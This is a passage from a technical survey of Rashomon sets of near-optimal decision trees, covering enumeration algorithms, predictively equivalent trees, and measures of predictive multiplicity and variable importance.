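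### ArborEnum and the order of thresholds

TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS treat "income at most 41.5" and "income at most 48.5" as unrelated yes/no features, although they give the same answer for nine of the ten borrowers. ArborEnum, which Heile and colleagues published in August 2026, is the first program to use the order of the thresholds to list a complete Rashomon set.

ArborEnum adapts a bound from Brita and colleagues, which says that moving a threshold past k cases changes the best achievable score by at most k. Their program compares the best score for each threshold with that of the best tree found so far, whereas ArborEnum compares it with the highest score allowed in the set. If that limit is 75 and the best tree with a certain threshold scores 85, ArborEnum skips every threshold fewer than ten cases away. It tests the middle of a range first because a failure there rules out thresholds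 on both sides.

There is an exact version and a faster version that uses quickly built subtrees, as PRAXIS does. Heile and colleagues ran both on 20 datasets with every threshold allowed, a depth limit of five, a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. Each run was limited to one processor core and 100 hours. The table shows average running times for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Thresholds | ArborEnum, exact | ArborEnum, fast | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
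|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 120 | 5 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 4 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| Bike rentals | 279 | 23 minutes | 8 seconds | 24 hours | 2 minutes |
| Diamonds | 2,074 | 4.6 hours | 39 seconds | did not finish | 22 hours |
| Adult | 27,237 | 39 hours | 5 minutes | did not finish | did not finish |
| Helena | 1,540,012 | did not finish | 3 minutes | did not finish | did not finish |

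The exact version finished on 14 of the 20 datasets, compared with six for SORTeD and two for TreeFARMS. The fast version was typically about 270 times faster than the exact one. Across all the datasets and three leaf penalties, it never found less than 94.5% of the trees on average, and it found them all on most datasets.

### What coarse thresholds leave out

A coarse choice of thresholds can replace every tree in the set. For the ten loans, allowing only the median of each feature raised the lowest penalised error from 0.15 to 0.35. The set then contained two trees, both with that error, and neither was among the eight found with the full list of thresholds.

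Heile and colleagues proved a general bound on how many errors restricting the thresholds can add. If every possible threshold is within m cases of an allowed one, the best tree of depth d built from the allowed thresholds makes at most (2^d − 1) × m more errors than the best tree of that depth with unrestricted thresholds. The bound holds because a tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 splits, and shifting each by m cases can change at most m predictions.

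This guarantee is weak for the grids people use. With 1,000 cases and ten quantiles per feature, a threshold can be up to 91 cases from the nearest allowed one. At depth three, the bound is 7 × 91 = 637 extra errors, more than guessing would produce. To guarantee at most ten extra errors, the analyst would need a threshold for every third case, or about 334 per feature.

Brita and colleagues found that, in practice, coarse thresholds reduce the best tree's accuracy only slightly. They have a larger effect on the set of near-optimal trees. Heile and colleagues tested this on eight real datasets, using a version of ArborEnum that starts without numerical thresholds and adds them in rounds. It usually found most of the features used by near-optimal trees early, but on some datasets new features kept appearing late in the run. The number of trees and the number of cases on which they disagree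 took longer to settle. A coarse grid can therefore be good enough for finding one accurate tree but still misrepresent the alternatives.

### What determines the size of the set

The number of nearly optimal trees depends heavily on the analyst's settings. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 10%, the COMPAS data have 265,000 such trees. With a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found 10^12, about four million times as many, using the same data and the same twelve yes/no features.

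The ArborEnum experiments separate the two settings. ArborEnum stores one entry for each distinct group of cases in the trees of the set, with separate entries if the same group occurs with different amounts of depth left. The number of entries roughly indicates how quickly the set grows, though it is not the number of trees.

| Leaf charge | Tolerance | COMPAS | Bike rentals | Diamonds | Diabetes |
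|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 7,854 | 677 | 115 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 80,977 | 6,215 | 429 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 5,512 | 80,817 | 173 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 3% | 133,985 | 814,521 | 1,190 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 1,742,674 | 5,951,647 | 290,858 | 371 |

The number of trees grows this fast because choices in separate branches multiply. If 100 subtrees are acceptable on the left of a split and 100 on the right, the split can produce up to 10,000 trees. A higher tolerance adds options in every branch. A lower leaf charge reduces the penalty for each extra split, so more trees with extra splits fall within the tolerance. For the bike rentals, halving the charge at a tolerance of 3% raised the number of entries from 677 to 814,521.

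For diabetes, a dataset of 253,680 people, the single entry means that the only near-optimal tree is one leaf that gives everyone the same prediction. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, an extra leaf has to prevent about 1,268 errors to offset its penalty, and no larger tree entered the set until the tolerance reached 5%. The set is small because the leaf penalty is high relative to how much the features can improve the predictions, so its size isn't evidence that there is one clear account of who gets diabetes.

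The size of the set also depends on which thresholds are allowed. If a tree has three splits, and each has ten thresholds that fit almost equally well, varying the thresholds can produce 1,000 members of the set. Many of the trees in a very large set may therefore split on the same features in the same order, with slightly different thresholds. Others make identical predictions. The raw count is a poor measure of how many different explanations the data support.

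### Noise and simple trees

Noisy outcomes make the set larger. Suppose two trees have three leaves each and misclassify 10% and 14% of the cases. At λ = 0.01, their penalised errors are 0.13 and 0.17, so the second tree is 31% worse and a tolerance of 10% excludes it. Now suppose chance flips each recorded outcome with a probability of 20%. A tree that used to misclassify a share e of the cases will then misclassify about

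0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.6e.

The two trees now have error rates of 26% and 28.4%, and penalised errors of 0.29 and 0.314. The second tree's penalised error is only 8% higher, so the tree belongs to the set. The noise shrank the gap between the error rates from 4 percentage points to 2.4, and it more than doubled the penalised error from which the tolerance is calculated.

The lowest error that trees can reach may be high even when the data have no noise. In the noise-free Monk2 dataset, for example, the label depends on how many of a robot's six attributes have a particular value, a rule that small trees can hardly express. Many different trees then capture a similar part of the pattern.

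Noise also favours small trees. If each extra leaf adds a penalty of 1 percentage point, a split that lowers the error by 2 points improves the tree's score. If chance flips 30% of the outcomes, the same split lowers the error by only 0.8 points, and the tree scores better without it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a related effect in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. On noisy data, complex models do worse on held-out cases, so analysts who tune model size end up with simpler models. Good models then make up a larger share of the models under consideration.

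Large Rashomon sets also tend to contain simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give a geometric argument for this. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a certain distance, where models are close if they give nearly the same predictions. If the set is large enough to include everything within that distance of one of its members, it must include a simple model. A set with a huge number of trees may still not meet this second condition if the trees are spread thinly.

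Heile and colleagues cite estimates from the same work that even a large Rashomon set, allowing five percentage points of extra error, contains only about 10^−37 per cent of all possible trees. A random search would therefore have almost no chance of finding such a set. Methods whose running time depends on the number of good trees also have an advantage over methods that may have to examine much of the space of possible trees.

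With a complete list, an analyst can check whether a simple tree is good enough. Xin and colleagues found the five smallest trees in the Monk2 set that classified more than 70% of the cases correctly, and even these differed quite a bit in structure.

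## Trees that look different but make the same predictions

In the Rashomon set for the ten loans, four of the eight trees use the same splits as the other four, but in the opposite order. Reversing two splits can change how a tree looks without changing any of its predictions, which is one reason the raw count of trees is misleading.

### Two trees for "A and B"

Two trees are *predictively equivalent* if they give the same prediction for every possible case, including cases unlike any in the data. Suppose A and B are yes/no features, and the rule is to predict "yes" only for cases that have both. One tree for this rule is:

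- Does the case have A?
  - No: predict "no".
  - Yes: does it have B?
    - No: predict "no".
    - Yes: predict "yes".

Another is:

- Does the case have B?
  - No: predict "no".
  - Yes: does it have A?
    - No: predict "no".
    - Yes: predict "yes".

The trees make the same prediction for all four combinations of A and B, but they behave differently when information is missing. If nobody knows whether a case has A, the first tree can't make a prediction. The second tree still predicts "no" if the case lacks B.

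The two trees also give the features different importance. A common score, Gini importance, adds up how much a feature's splits lower the impurity. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present in half the cases. The impurity before any split is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.375. Splitting on A lowers it to 0.25, and then splitting on B lowers it to 0. The first tree gives A an importance of 0.125 and B an importance of 0.25, and the second tree gives the reverse.

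In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) extended this example to a rule that requires ten features at once, with two irrelevant features added. They grew three equivalent trees from the same data with different random seeds. The importance of each feature varied widely between the trees, and one of the ten relevant features scored close to zero, like the irrelevant ones. In a large sample, each question in such a tree gets twice the importance of the question before it, so the last gets half the total and the first about 0.1%, although all ten features matter equally.

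### Rewriting a tree as a formula

McTavish and colleagues remove the order of the questions by turning each tree into a logical formula:

1. For each leaf that predicts "yes", join the answers on its path with "and". Then join the conditions for all these leaves with "or".
2. Do the same for the leaves that predict "no".
3. Shorten both formulas with the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. It finds every condition that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary part, then keeps the smallest selection that covers all the cases.
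4. Treat two trees as equivalent if their shortened formulas are the same.

In the tree that splits on A first, the "no" leaves cover the cases "not A, or (A and not B)". A case without B gets "no" whether or not it has A, so the formula shortens to "not A, or not B". In the tree that splits on B first, the "no" leaves cover "not B, or (B and not A)", which shortens to the same formula.

The shortest formula can omit a valid reason for a prediction. Suppose a tree splits on A first, then on B if A is true and on C if A is false, and predicts "yes" if the second feature is true. Its shortest formula is "(A and B), or (not A and C)". Any case with both B and C gets "yes" regardless of A, but the formula omits this condition because the other two already cover every such case. McTavish and colleagues therefore also compute the full list of minimal conditions, known as the Blake canonical form.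 They take two conditions that conflict on one feature, drop that feature and join what remains, which here gives "B and C".

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticise this method because some rules have several equally short formulas, so a program could report equivalent trees as different unless it always breaks ties in the same way. McTavish and colleagues require consistent tie-breaking, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that it is hard to guarantee in practice. Comparing the full lists avoids the problem because each rule has only one such list.

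The other objection is the running time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built trees whose full lists grow exponentially with tree size. Standard software took 46 minutes to shorten the formulas for a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after almost 42 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

Their own test needs no formula. It compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different prediction. If no case could follow both paths in any of these pairs, the trees are equivalent. The two trees for "A and B" have four such pairs, and each contains a contradiction, such as one path requiring B and the other requiring its absence. The test took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes. Exponential running time is a minor problem for the small trees in most Rashomon sets, where the formula is also short enough to read.

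### Missing values and the cost of asking

A formula gives a prediction whenever the known values determine it. Suppose again that half the cases have A and half have B, independently, and that each value is missing half the time. Following the tree that starts with A gives a prediction for 37.5% of cases, and the formula gives one for 50%. The formula's prediction always matches the one the tree would make with complete data, no matter why values are missing, so the analyst does not have to guess them.

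McTavish and colleagues tested this on trees of depth three grown with CART. After they deleted half of the yes/no values at random, the formula gave predictions for 2.4 times as many cases as following the tree did on the COMPAS re-arrest data, 2.6 times as many on breast cancer, 3.4 times on coupons and 3.9 times on wine quality. In this test, each yes/no feature went missing independently, but if a borrower's income is unknown, every income threshold is missing at once. When they deleted all the thresholds of a feature together, fewer cases got a prediction, but a substantial share still did.

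An appendix to the same paper gives a simpler procedure with the same results. It follows both branches wherever a value is missing and makes a prediction only if all the leaves it reaches agree.

The order of the questions also affects the cost of a prediction. Suppose measuring A costs $10, measuring B costs $1, and half the cases have each feature. Starting with A costs $10.50 on average, because half the cases also need B measured, while starting with B costs $6 on average.

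McTavish and colleagues assigned random costs from 1 to 10 to the features in twelve datasets and trained a program to choose which value to obtain next. The program stopped when the known values satisfied one of the conditions on the full list. It reduced the average cost on every dataset except one, where the tree had only one split. It sometimes lowered the cost of using trees that another program had already optimised for cost. That other program had searched only trees within limits on depth and size, and a larger equivalent tree can be cheaper to use.

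### What share of a Rashomon set is duplicates

To count trees that duplicate each other's predictions, McTavish and colleagues listed all trees of depth up to three whose error, plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, was within 0.02 of the lowest. This tolerance is a fixed amount, not a percentage. On eleven of twelve datasets, between 66% and 92% of the trees were duplicates of others in the set. The exception was an easy flower-classification task with only two near-optimal trees, which made different predictions.

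Many duplicates contain a pointless split, one whose two leaves make the same prediction. Such a split adds only 0.01 to the penalised error, so the best tree can gain two of them and stay in the set. Almost any feature works for a pointless split, so the number of these trees grows quickly.

The formula method still misses some duplicates, because it treats thresholds on the same feature as unrelated. Suppose one tree predicts "defaults" if income is at most 41.5. Another predicts it if income is at most 23.5, and otherwise predicts it only if income is at most 41.5. The trees make the same predictions, because every income up to 23.5 is also below 41.5, but their formulas differ.

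McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, corrected this with a test that tracks each feature's possible range. Their program also avoids comparing every pair of trees. It keeps a list of cases on which trees in the collection differ, and runs each new tree on that list. It runs the full test only if the new tree matches an earlier one on every case. If the test shows that the two trees differ, the program adds a case that separates them to the list. The table gives averages over five subsets of each dataset.

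| Dataset | All trees | Without pointless splits | Different formulas | Different predictions for some possible case | Share of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 | 95% |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 | 94% |
| FICO (credit risk) | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 | 82% |

Some of the duplicates are easy to remove. Among the trees without pointless splits, the share of duplicates is between 62% and 84%.

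Even the last count can be too high, because it includes trees that differ only on impossible cases. For example, the breast cancer data record the area and perimeter of cell nuclei. Two trees count as different even if they disagree only about nuclei with a large area and a tiny perimeter, which cannot exist.

### Whether duplicates should count

Equivalent trees distort results that average over a Rashomon set. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, a method Jon Donnelly and colleagues published in 2023, measures a feature's importance in every near-optimal tree and repeats this on many resamples of the data, so a rule that can be written as many equivalent trees gets more weight in the average.

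McTavish and colleagues tested how duplicate trees, which express the same rule, affect estimates of feature importance. In their artificial data, a feature C matched "A and B" 95% of the time, the outcome matched C 95% of the time, and the correct importance of A and B was zero. Keeping only one tree per rule brought the estimates for all three features 22% to 23% closer to the truth. On the COMPAS data, removing duplicates shifted the importance distributions by at most 7 percentage points at any value, but on Dutch data about reoffending the shift reached 23 points.

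In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping trees that duplicate each other's predictions, because the number of near-optimal trees that support a rule is evidence for that rule. They use the trees as a committee to choose which cases people should label next, giving more weight to trees with lower penalised error.

This argument is weak for exact duplicates. The rule "A and B and C" has six equivalent trees, one for each order of the questions, while a rule with a single feature has one, and this ratio is the same for any dataset. Weighting trees by penalised error does not correct this imbalance, because equivalent trees of the same size get the same weight. The argument is stronger for rules that are similar but not identical. If many neighbouring thresholds fit well, the data at least support a threshold in that region, although the number of such trees also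 depends on how many thresholds the analyst allows.

### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Predictive equivalence is stricter than agreement on the training data, which is stricter than equal accuracy. The earlier age examples show the difference.

| Relation | Example | Who gets different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every possible case | The two trees for "A and B" | Nobody |
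| Same prediction for every training case | Thresholds of 36 and 45, with nobody in the data between 34 and 46 | New people aged 37 to 45 |
| Same accuracy, different predictions | Thresholds of 32.5 and 47.5, with one error each, if the people aged 34 and 46 had given the opposite answers | Both of those people, and new people aged 33 to 47 |

The two trees for "A and B" make the same prediction for every input, so no new data can distinguish them. Thresholds of 36 and 45 would give different predictions for a 40-year-old. Thresholds of 32.5 and 47.5 already give different predictions for two people in the data, though they produce the same total number of errors.

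Trees can also agree on every training case without sharing a feature. If everyone in the training data has both A and B or neither, a tree that splits on A and one that splits on B make identical predictions for them. The trees disagree on anyone who has only one of the two.

Researchers often group trees by their predictions on the data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* calls each distinct list of predictions a pattern and counts patterns instead of models. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) keep one tree per pattern because complicated rules, which more trees can express, would otherwise be over-represented. Grouping on the training data alone would merge the trees with thresholds of 36 and 45, even though they make opposite predictions for a 40-year-old.

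### How many explanations the loans support

All eight trees for the ten loans classify every borrower correctly, so they form a single pattern. They are also four pairs of equivalent trees, which gives four rules. The rules predict "defaults" if:

- income is at most 41.5 and debt payments are above 17.5%;
- income is at most 41.5 and debt payments are above 27.5%;
- income is at most 48.5 and debt payments are above 27.5%;
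- income is at most 23.5 or debt payments are above 43.5%.

A loan officer would probably see two explanations here. According to the first three rules, borrowers default when a low income coincides with high debt payments, while in the last rule either problem is enough if it is severe. For an applicant with an income of 60 and debt payments of 60%, the first three rules would predict repayment and the last would predict default.

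None of the three counts (eight trees, four rules, one pattern) matches the number of explanations, which is two. Removing exact duplicates still leaves rules that differ only slightly in their thresholds, while grouping by training predictions merges rules that make different predictions for new applicants. The 641 rules for COMPAS may likewise include many near-copies. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* makes a related point about patterns, that a set can contain many that hardly differ or a few that differ a lot. The number of rules should therefore be accompanied by a measure of how much they differ.

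Measures of distance between trees can also count reordered splits as a real difference. Bertsimas and Digalakis compare trees by their paths and ignore the order of the splits within each path, which works if every path contains the same tests in both trees. But the tree that starts with A has a path with the single test "not A", and the tree that starts with B does not, so their measure gives a nonzero distance between two trees with identical predictions. Dwyer and Holte's region stability has the same limitation. If half the cases have each feature, it gives the two trees a similarity of only 25%. Some of the instability found with structural measures may therefore not affect predictions.

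### Where the order of the questions still matters

Equivalent trees can lead to different explanations for the same prediction. For example, the last loan rule predicts "defaults" for an applicant with an income of 20 and debt payments of 50%. A tree that starts with income reaches that prediction after one question, so the stated reason is low income. If the tree starts with debt, the stated reason is high debt payments. If the applicant followed the first explanation and raised their income to 30, the prediction would still be "defaults".

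Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that equivalent trees have the same full list of minimal sufficient reasons. A lender could therefore tell this applicant that either problem is enough for a refusal, whichever tree it uses. The path through the tree is a less reliable explanation, because it can omit a second reason or include an unnecessary condition. In the tree for "A and B" that starts with A, a case with A but not B follows a path that tests both, although the lack of B alone decides the prediction.

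Trees that always predict the same class can still give different probabilities. Suppose four equally large groups have these shares of "yes": 90% with both A and B, 40% with only A, 20% with only B, and 0% with neither. Both trees for "A and B" predict "no" for somebody with only A. The tree that starts with A puts that person in a leaf with 40% "yes". The tree that starts with B puts them in a leaf with everyone who lacks B, which has 20% "yes". Anyone who uses these probabilities has to treat the two trees as different models.

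## How far equally accurate trees disagree on cases and on variables

The four rules all fit the ten loans perfectly, but they conflict for some new applicants. The number of rules does not show how many applicants are affected, or whether the rules differ in how much they depend on income and debt. Researchers measure these two kinds of disagreement separately, because trees can agree on nearly every case and still use different variables.

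### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures of conflict between predictions in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a reference model, usually the most accurate one, with all competitors whose error is within a chosen tolerance of its own. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one competitor's prediction differs from the reference model's. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor differs from the reference model.

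Suppose three trees classify ten cases:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Reference tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Tree A | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Tree B | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

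Each tree makes two errors. Tree A differs from the reference on cases 4, 5, 9 and 10, and tree B differs on cases 3 and 10. The discrepancy is 40%, because switching from the reference to another tree would change at most four of the ten predictions. The ambiguity is 50%, because five people's predictions depend on which tree the analyst picks.

A case counts towards ambiguity whenever the trees disagree on it, so the choice of reference tree does not matter. Equivalent trees do not affect either measure, because they add no new predictions.

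When two trees give opposite predictions for a yes/no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than their total number of errors. If the reference tree's error rate is R and a competitor's is at most R + ε, the discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. In the example this limit is 40%, which tree A reaches.

Ambiguity has no such limit. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two yes/no features, where each of the four combinations has 25 cases and the outcome is "yes" if exactly one feature is present. A tree with three leaves can classify three of the combinations correctly but must get the fourth wrong. It can be any of the four, which gives four equally good sets of predictions. Any two of them differ on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%, but the ambiguity is 100%. (Marx and colleagues obtain the same figures with linear classifiers, which add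 up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off.)

### Measured disagreement on cases

Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear classifiers on eight datasets about re-arrest and failure to appear in court. For each person, their program searched for the most accurate classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The best classifier on that data had an error rate of 32.7%, so the upper limit on discrepancy was 66%.

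The conflicts affected some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent re-arrest, 72.9% of African Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement for trees. It computes ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two trees disagree, over complete Rashomon sets. In one set of more than two million trees, ambiguity was about 0.52, so all the trees agreed on just under half of the cases.

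Without a complete set, an analyst can look for conflicts by retraining the model several times with different settings or data, but finding none does not show that none exist. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend retraining as a practical check that works for any kind of model, but they find that it underestimates ambiguity. Marx and colleagues found the same when they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the COMPAS data, which gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44% and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%.

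Even a complete list of trees depends on how a program labels the leaves. Suppose a leaf in a tree for 1,000 cases holds 30 "yes" and 28 "no" cases. Changing its prediction from "yes" to "no" adds two errors, or 0.2 percentage points, but reverses the prediction for 58 cases. TreeFARMS leaves out the "no" version because it always gives a leaf the more common outcome among its cases. ArborEnum keeps both versions if they are within the limit. The two programs can therefore produce different measures of ambiguity for the same data.

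### How conflict grows with the tolerance

Raising the tolerance can only add trees to the set, so neither measure can fall. In the earlier logistic example, where the tree has one threshold, moving that threshold by δ flips a share δ of the predictions and adds about δ² to the error. If the tolerance is 0.25 percentage points of extra error, the threshold can move by 0.05 in either direction. The discrepancy is then 5%, and the ambiguity is 10% because it counts the cases on both sides. Quadrupling the tolerance to one percentage point doubles both figures. In this example, both measures grow with the square root of the tolerance, so a small tolerance can produce noticeable conflict.

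Ambiguity grows faster than discrepancy as trees get larger. Suppose a tree has four such thresholds in separate parts of the data, and the tolerance is again 0.25 percentage points. A competitor can move any one threshold by 0.05 in either direction, which flips 5% of cases. The eight possible moves flip different cases, so the ambiguity is 40%. A single competitor that moves all four thresholds must divide the tolerance among them. It flips the most cases by moving each threshold by 0.025, so the discrepancy is 10%.

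Ambiguity counts a case the same way whether one tree in two million predicts differently from the rest or the trees are evenly divided. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also propose an individual conflict ratio, which measures how much the models disagree about one person. Equivalent trees distort such a ratio but not ambiguity.

The ratio also mostly reflects the less accurate models in the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the average model in a Rashomon set has nearly as much error as the tolerance allows when the dataset is large. Suppose a model could flip any of 1,000 predictions, each flip added one error, and the tolerance allowed three extra errors. There are 1,000 ways to flip one prediction, about 500,000 ways to flip two and about 166 million ways to flip three, so more than 99% of the models would make all three extra errors.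 Trees cannot flip single predictions this freely, but their Rashomon sets also grow steeply with the tolerance.

For models that predict probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a case as ambiguous if some competing model changes its estimated risk by at least a chosen amount. In the logistic example, the case at 0.52 has an estimated risk of 72% or 31% depending on the threshold, so it is ambiguous for any chosen amount up to about 40 percentage points. The paper also interprets ambiguity as the share of applicants who would get no prediction if a lender refused to predict whenever good models conflicted.

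### How much a tree relies on a variable

*Model reliance* measures how much a model's error rises when the analyst scrambles one variable, so that its values no longer belong to the right cases. The model itself stays the same. Xin and colleagues scramble a variable by dividing the data into two halves and swapping its values between them. They then calculate

model reliance = (error after scrambling + λ × leaves) / (original error + λ × leaves).

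A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the variable does not change the error. *Model class reliance* gives the smallest and largest model reliance over the Rashomon set. A high minimum means that every good tree depends on the variable, and a low maximum means that none does.

The ten loans are a convenient example because the whole set contains only four rules. The table pairs each borrower with all ten incomes in turn, or all ten debt levels, and gives the average error, so the result doesn't depend on one particular swap. Every rule has zero error before any swap.

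| Rule for predicting "defaults" | Error with income scrambled | Error with debt scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 41.5 and debt above 17.5% | 40% | 24% |
| Income at most 41.5 and debt above 27.5% | 34% | 26% |
| Income at most 48.5 and debt above 27.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Income at most 23.5 or debt above 43.5% | 28% | 28% |

Each tree has three leaves, so at λ = 0.05 its leaf penalty is 0.15, and the first rule's reliance on income is (0.40 + 0.15)/0.15, or 3.7. Across all the good trees, model class reliance is 2.9 to 3.7 for income and 2.6 to 3.2 for debt. Both minimums are well above 1, so every good tree relies on both variables.

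None of the four rules relies more on debt than on income, even though the ranges for the two variables overlap. Model class reliance gives a separate range for each variable, so it does not show which values occur together in the same tree.

Xin and colleagues calculated exact ranges for how much good trees rely on each feature in real datasets. They included every tree within 5% of the lowest penalised error, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The COMPAS data have twelve yes/no features about sex, age, juvenile record and number of prior offences. The features for prior offences generally had high maximums, so some good trees, though not necessarily all, relied on them heavily.

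The data on coupons for bars had a clearer pattern. Two features, going to bars one to three times a month and going four to eight times, had much higher minimum and maximum importance than the rest. They were the most important features in all the good trees, which makes sense because people who already go to bars are more likely to accept a coupon for one. The coffee-house data had the same pattern for visits to coffee houses. In both datasets, the two leading features are answers to the same survey question, so the good trees agreed on one variable, how often someone goes to that kind of place.

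These calculations do not always require the complete set of trees. Minimums and maximums are hard to estimate from samples because they depend on extreme trees, but a random quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the ranges, and even 1% or 5% generally came close.

### Rankings from one tree and from many

Arslan and colleagues tested whether one tree ranks variables in the same order as a large set of trees. They removed each variable, rather than scrambling it, and measured how much the scores worsened for the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares each ranking with the one from 10,000 trees.

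| Dataset | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Car evaluation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Banknotes | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Bar coupons | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Annealing | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank marketing | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the bank marketing data, the ranking from the best tree put only about 39% of pairs of variables in the same order as the ranking from 10,000 trees. A single tree does badly here because removing a variable that the best tree does not use leaves the best score unchanged, so all such variables tie at zero.

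A moderately large set of trees removes much of this disagreement. With 100 trees, the five most important variables matched those from 10,000 trees on six of these seven datasets, but the full ranking of variables needed more trees to stabilize.

### The Rashomon importance distribution

Even a complete list of the good trees for one dataset depends on chance in the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases and listed the good trees for each. The number of good trees per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured reliance on a variable as the rise in error, so zero means no reliance. For one variable, reliance among the good trees ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would conclude from the first sample that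 some good trees do not need the variable, and from the second that all of them do.

Their method, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the two sources of variation:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. List all trees whose penalised error is within the tolerance of the best for that sample.
3. Calculate the variable's importance in each tree, and find the share of trees in which it is at most k, for every value of k.
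4. Repeat this for many samples and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of importance instead of a range, so an analyst can read off, for example, the probability that a variable's importance is above zero. Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many good trees it has. Suppose 2 of the 10 good trees in one sample do not rely on a variable, and 900 of the 1,000 good trees in another do not. The method averages 20% and 90% to get 55%, whereas pooling all the trees would give 89%.

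One theorem shows how many samples are enough. To keep an estimated share within t of the value that infinitely many bootstrap samples would give, with probability 1 − δ, the analyst needs at least

ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

samples. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 738. (Donnelly and colleagues also state that 471 samples give a margin of 0.075 with 90% confidence, but by their formula the confidence is 99%.) The theorem covers only the error from using a limited number of bootstrap samples. It does not show that the distribution matches the true importance of the variable.

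Another theorem makes that connection, but it assumes that models with errors similar to those of the true process also use the variables in a similar way. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for linear models and for models that add up a curve for each variable, but the assumption can fail for trees. If the data contain an exact copy of a variable, a tree that uses the copy has the same error as a tree that uses the original, but scrambling the original does not affect the tree that uses the copy.

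In simulations with four known processes, Donnelly and colleagues' method correctly separated the variables that affected the outcome from those that did not. So did four other methods, including three based on random forests. The methods differed more in how well they recovered the size of each variable's importance. Donnelly and colleagues built an interval for each variable from one dataset, then checked whether it contained the true process's reliance on that variable in 500 new datasets. Their intervals contained it 95% of the time, while every competing method failed almost completely for at least one variable.

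They also compared intervals from 50 independent datasets for each process. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the median similarity on the noisy processes was 0.69 for their method and below 0.55 for methods that used the Rashomon set of a single dataset. Both tests favour wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the true value and to overlap, so the results do not show that the method estimates importance more precisely.

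The application to real data used 14,614 cells infected with HIV and 100 candidate variables to find genes that predict a high level of the virus's RNA. LINC00486, a gene not previously linked to HIV, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. Three genes with known links to HIV also ranked highly, which supports the method.

Donnelly and colleagues found that LINC00486's range of reliance included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so good trees could do without the gene. This contradicts their description of the result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. The evidence supports the weaker claim that most good trees use it. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot measure how much the result would vary between people.

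Later work has addressed two limitations. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) allows for relevant variables that the researcher never measured. It raises the tolerance enough that, with high probability, the Rashomon set from the sample contains every good model for the whole population. It then gives an interval that covers a variable's importance in all of those models at once. The larger set also includes worse models, which widens the intervals. The 2026 equivalence test from McTavish and colleagues lets analysts remove duplicate trees before averaging.

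### Three sources of disagreement

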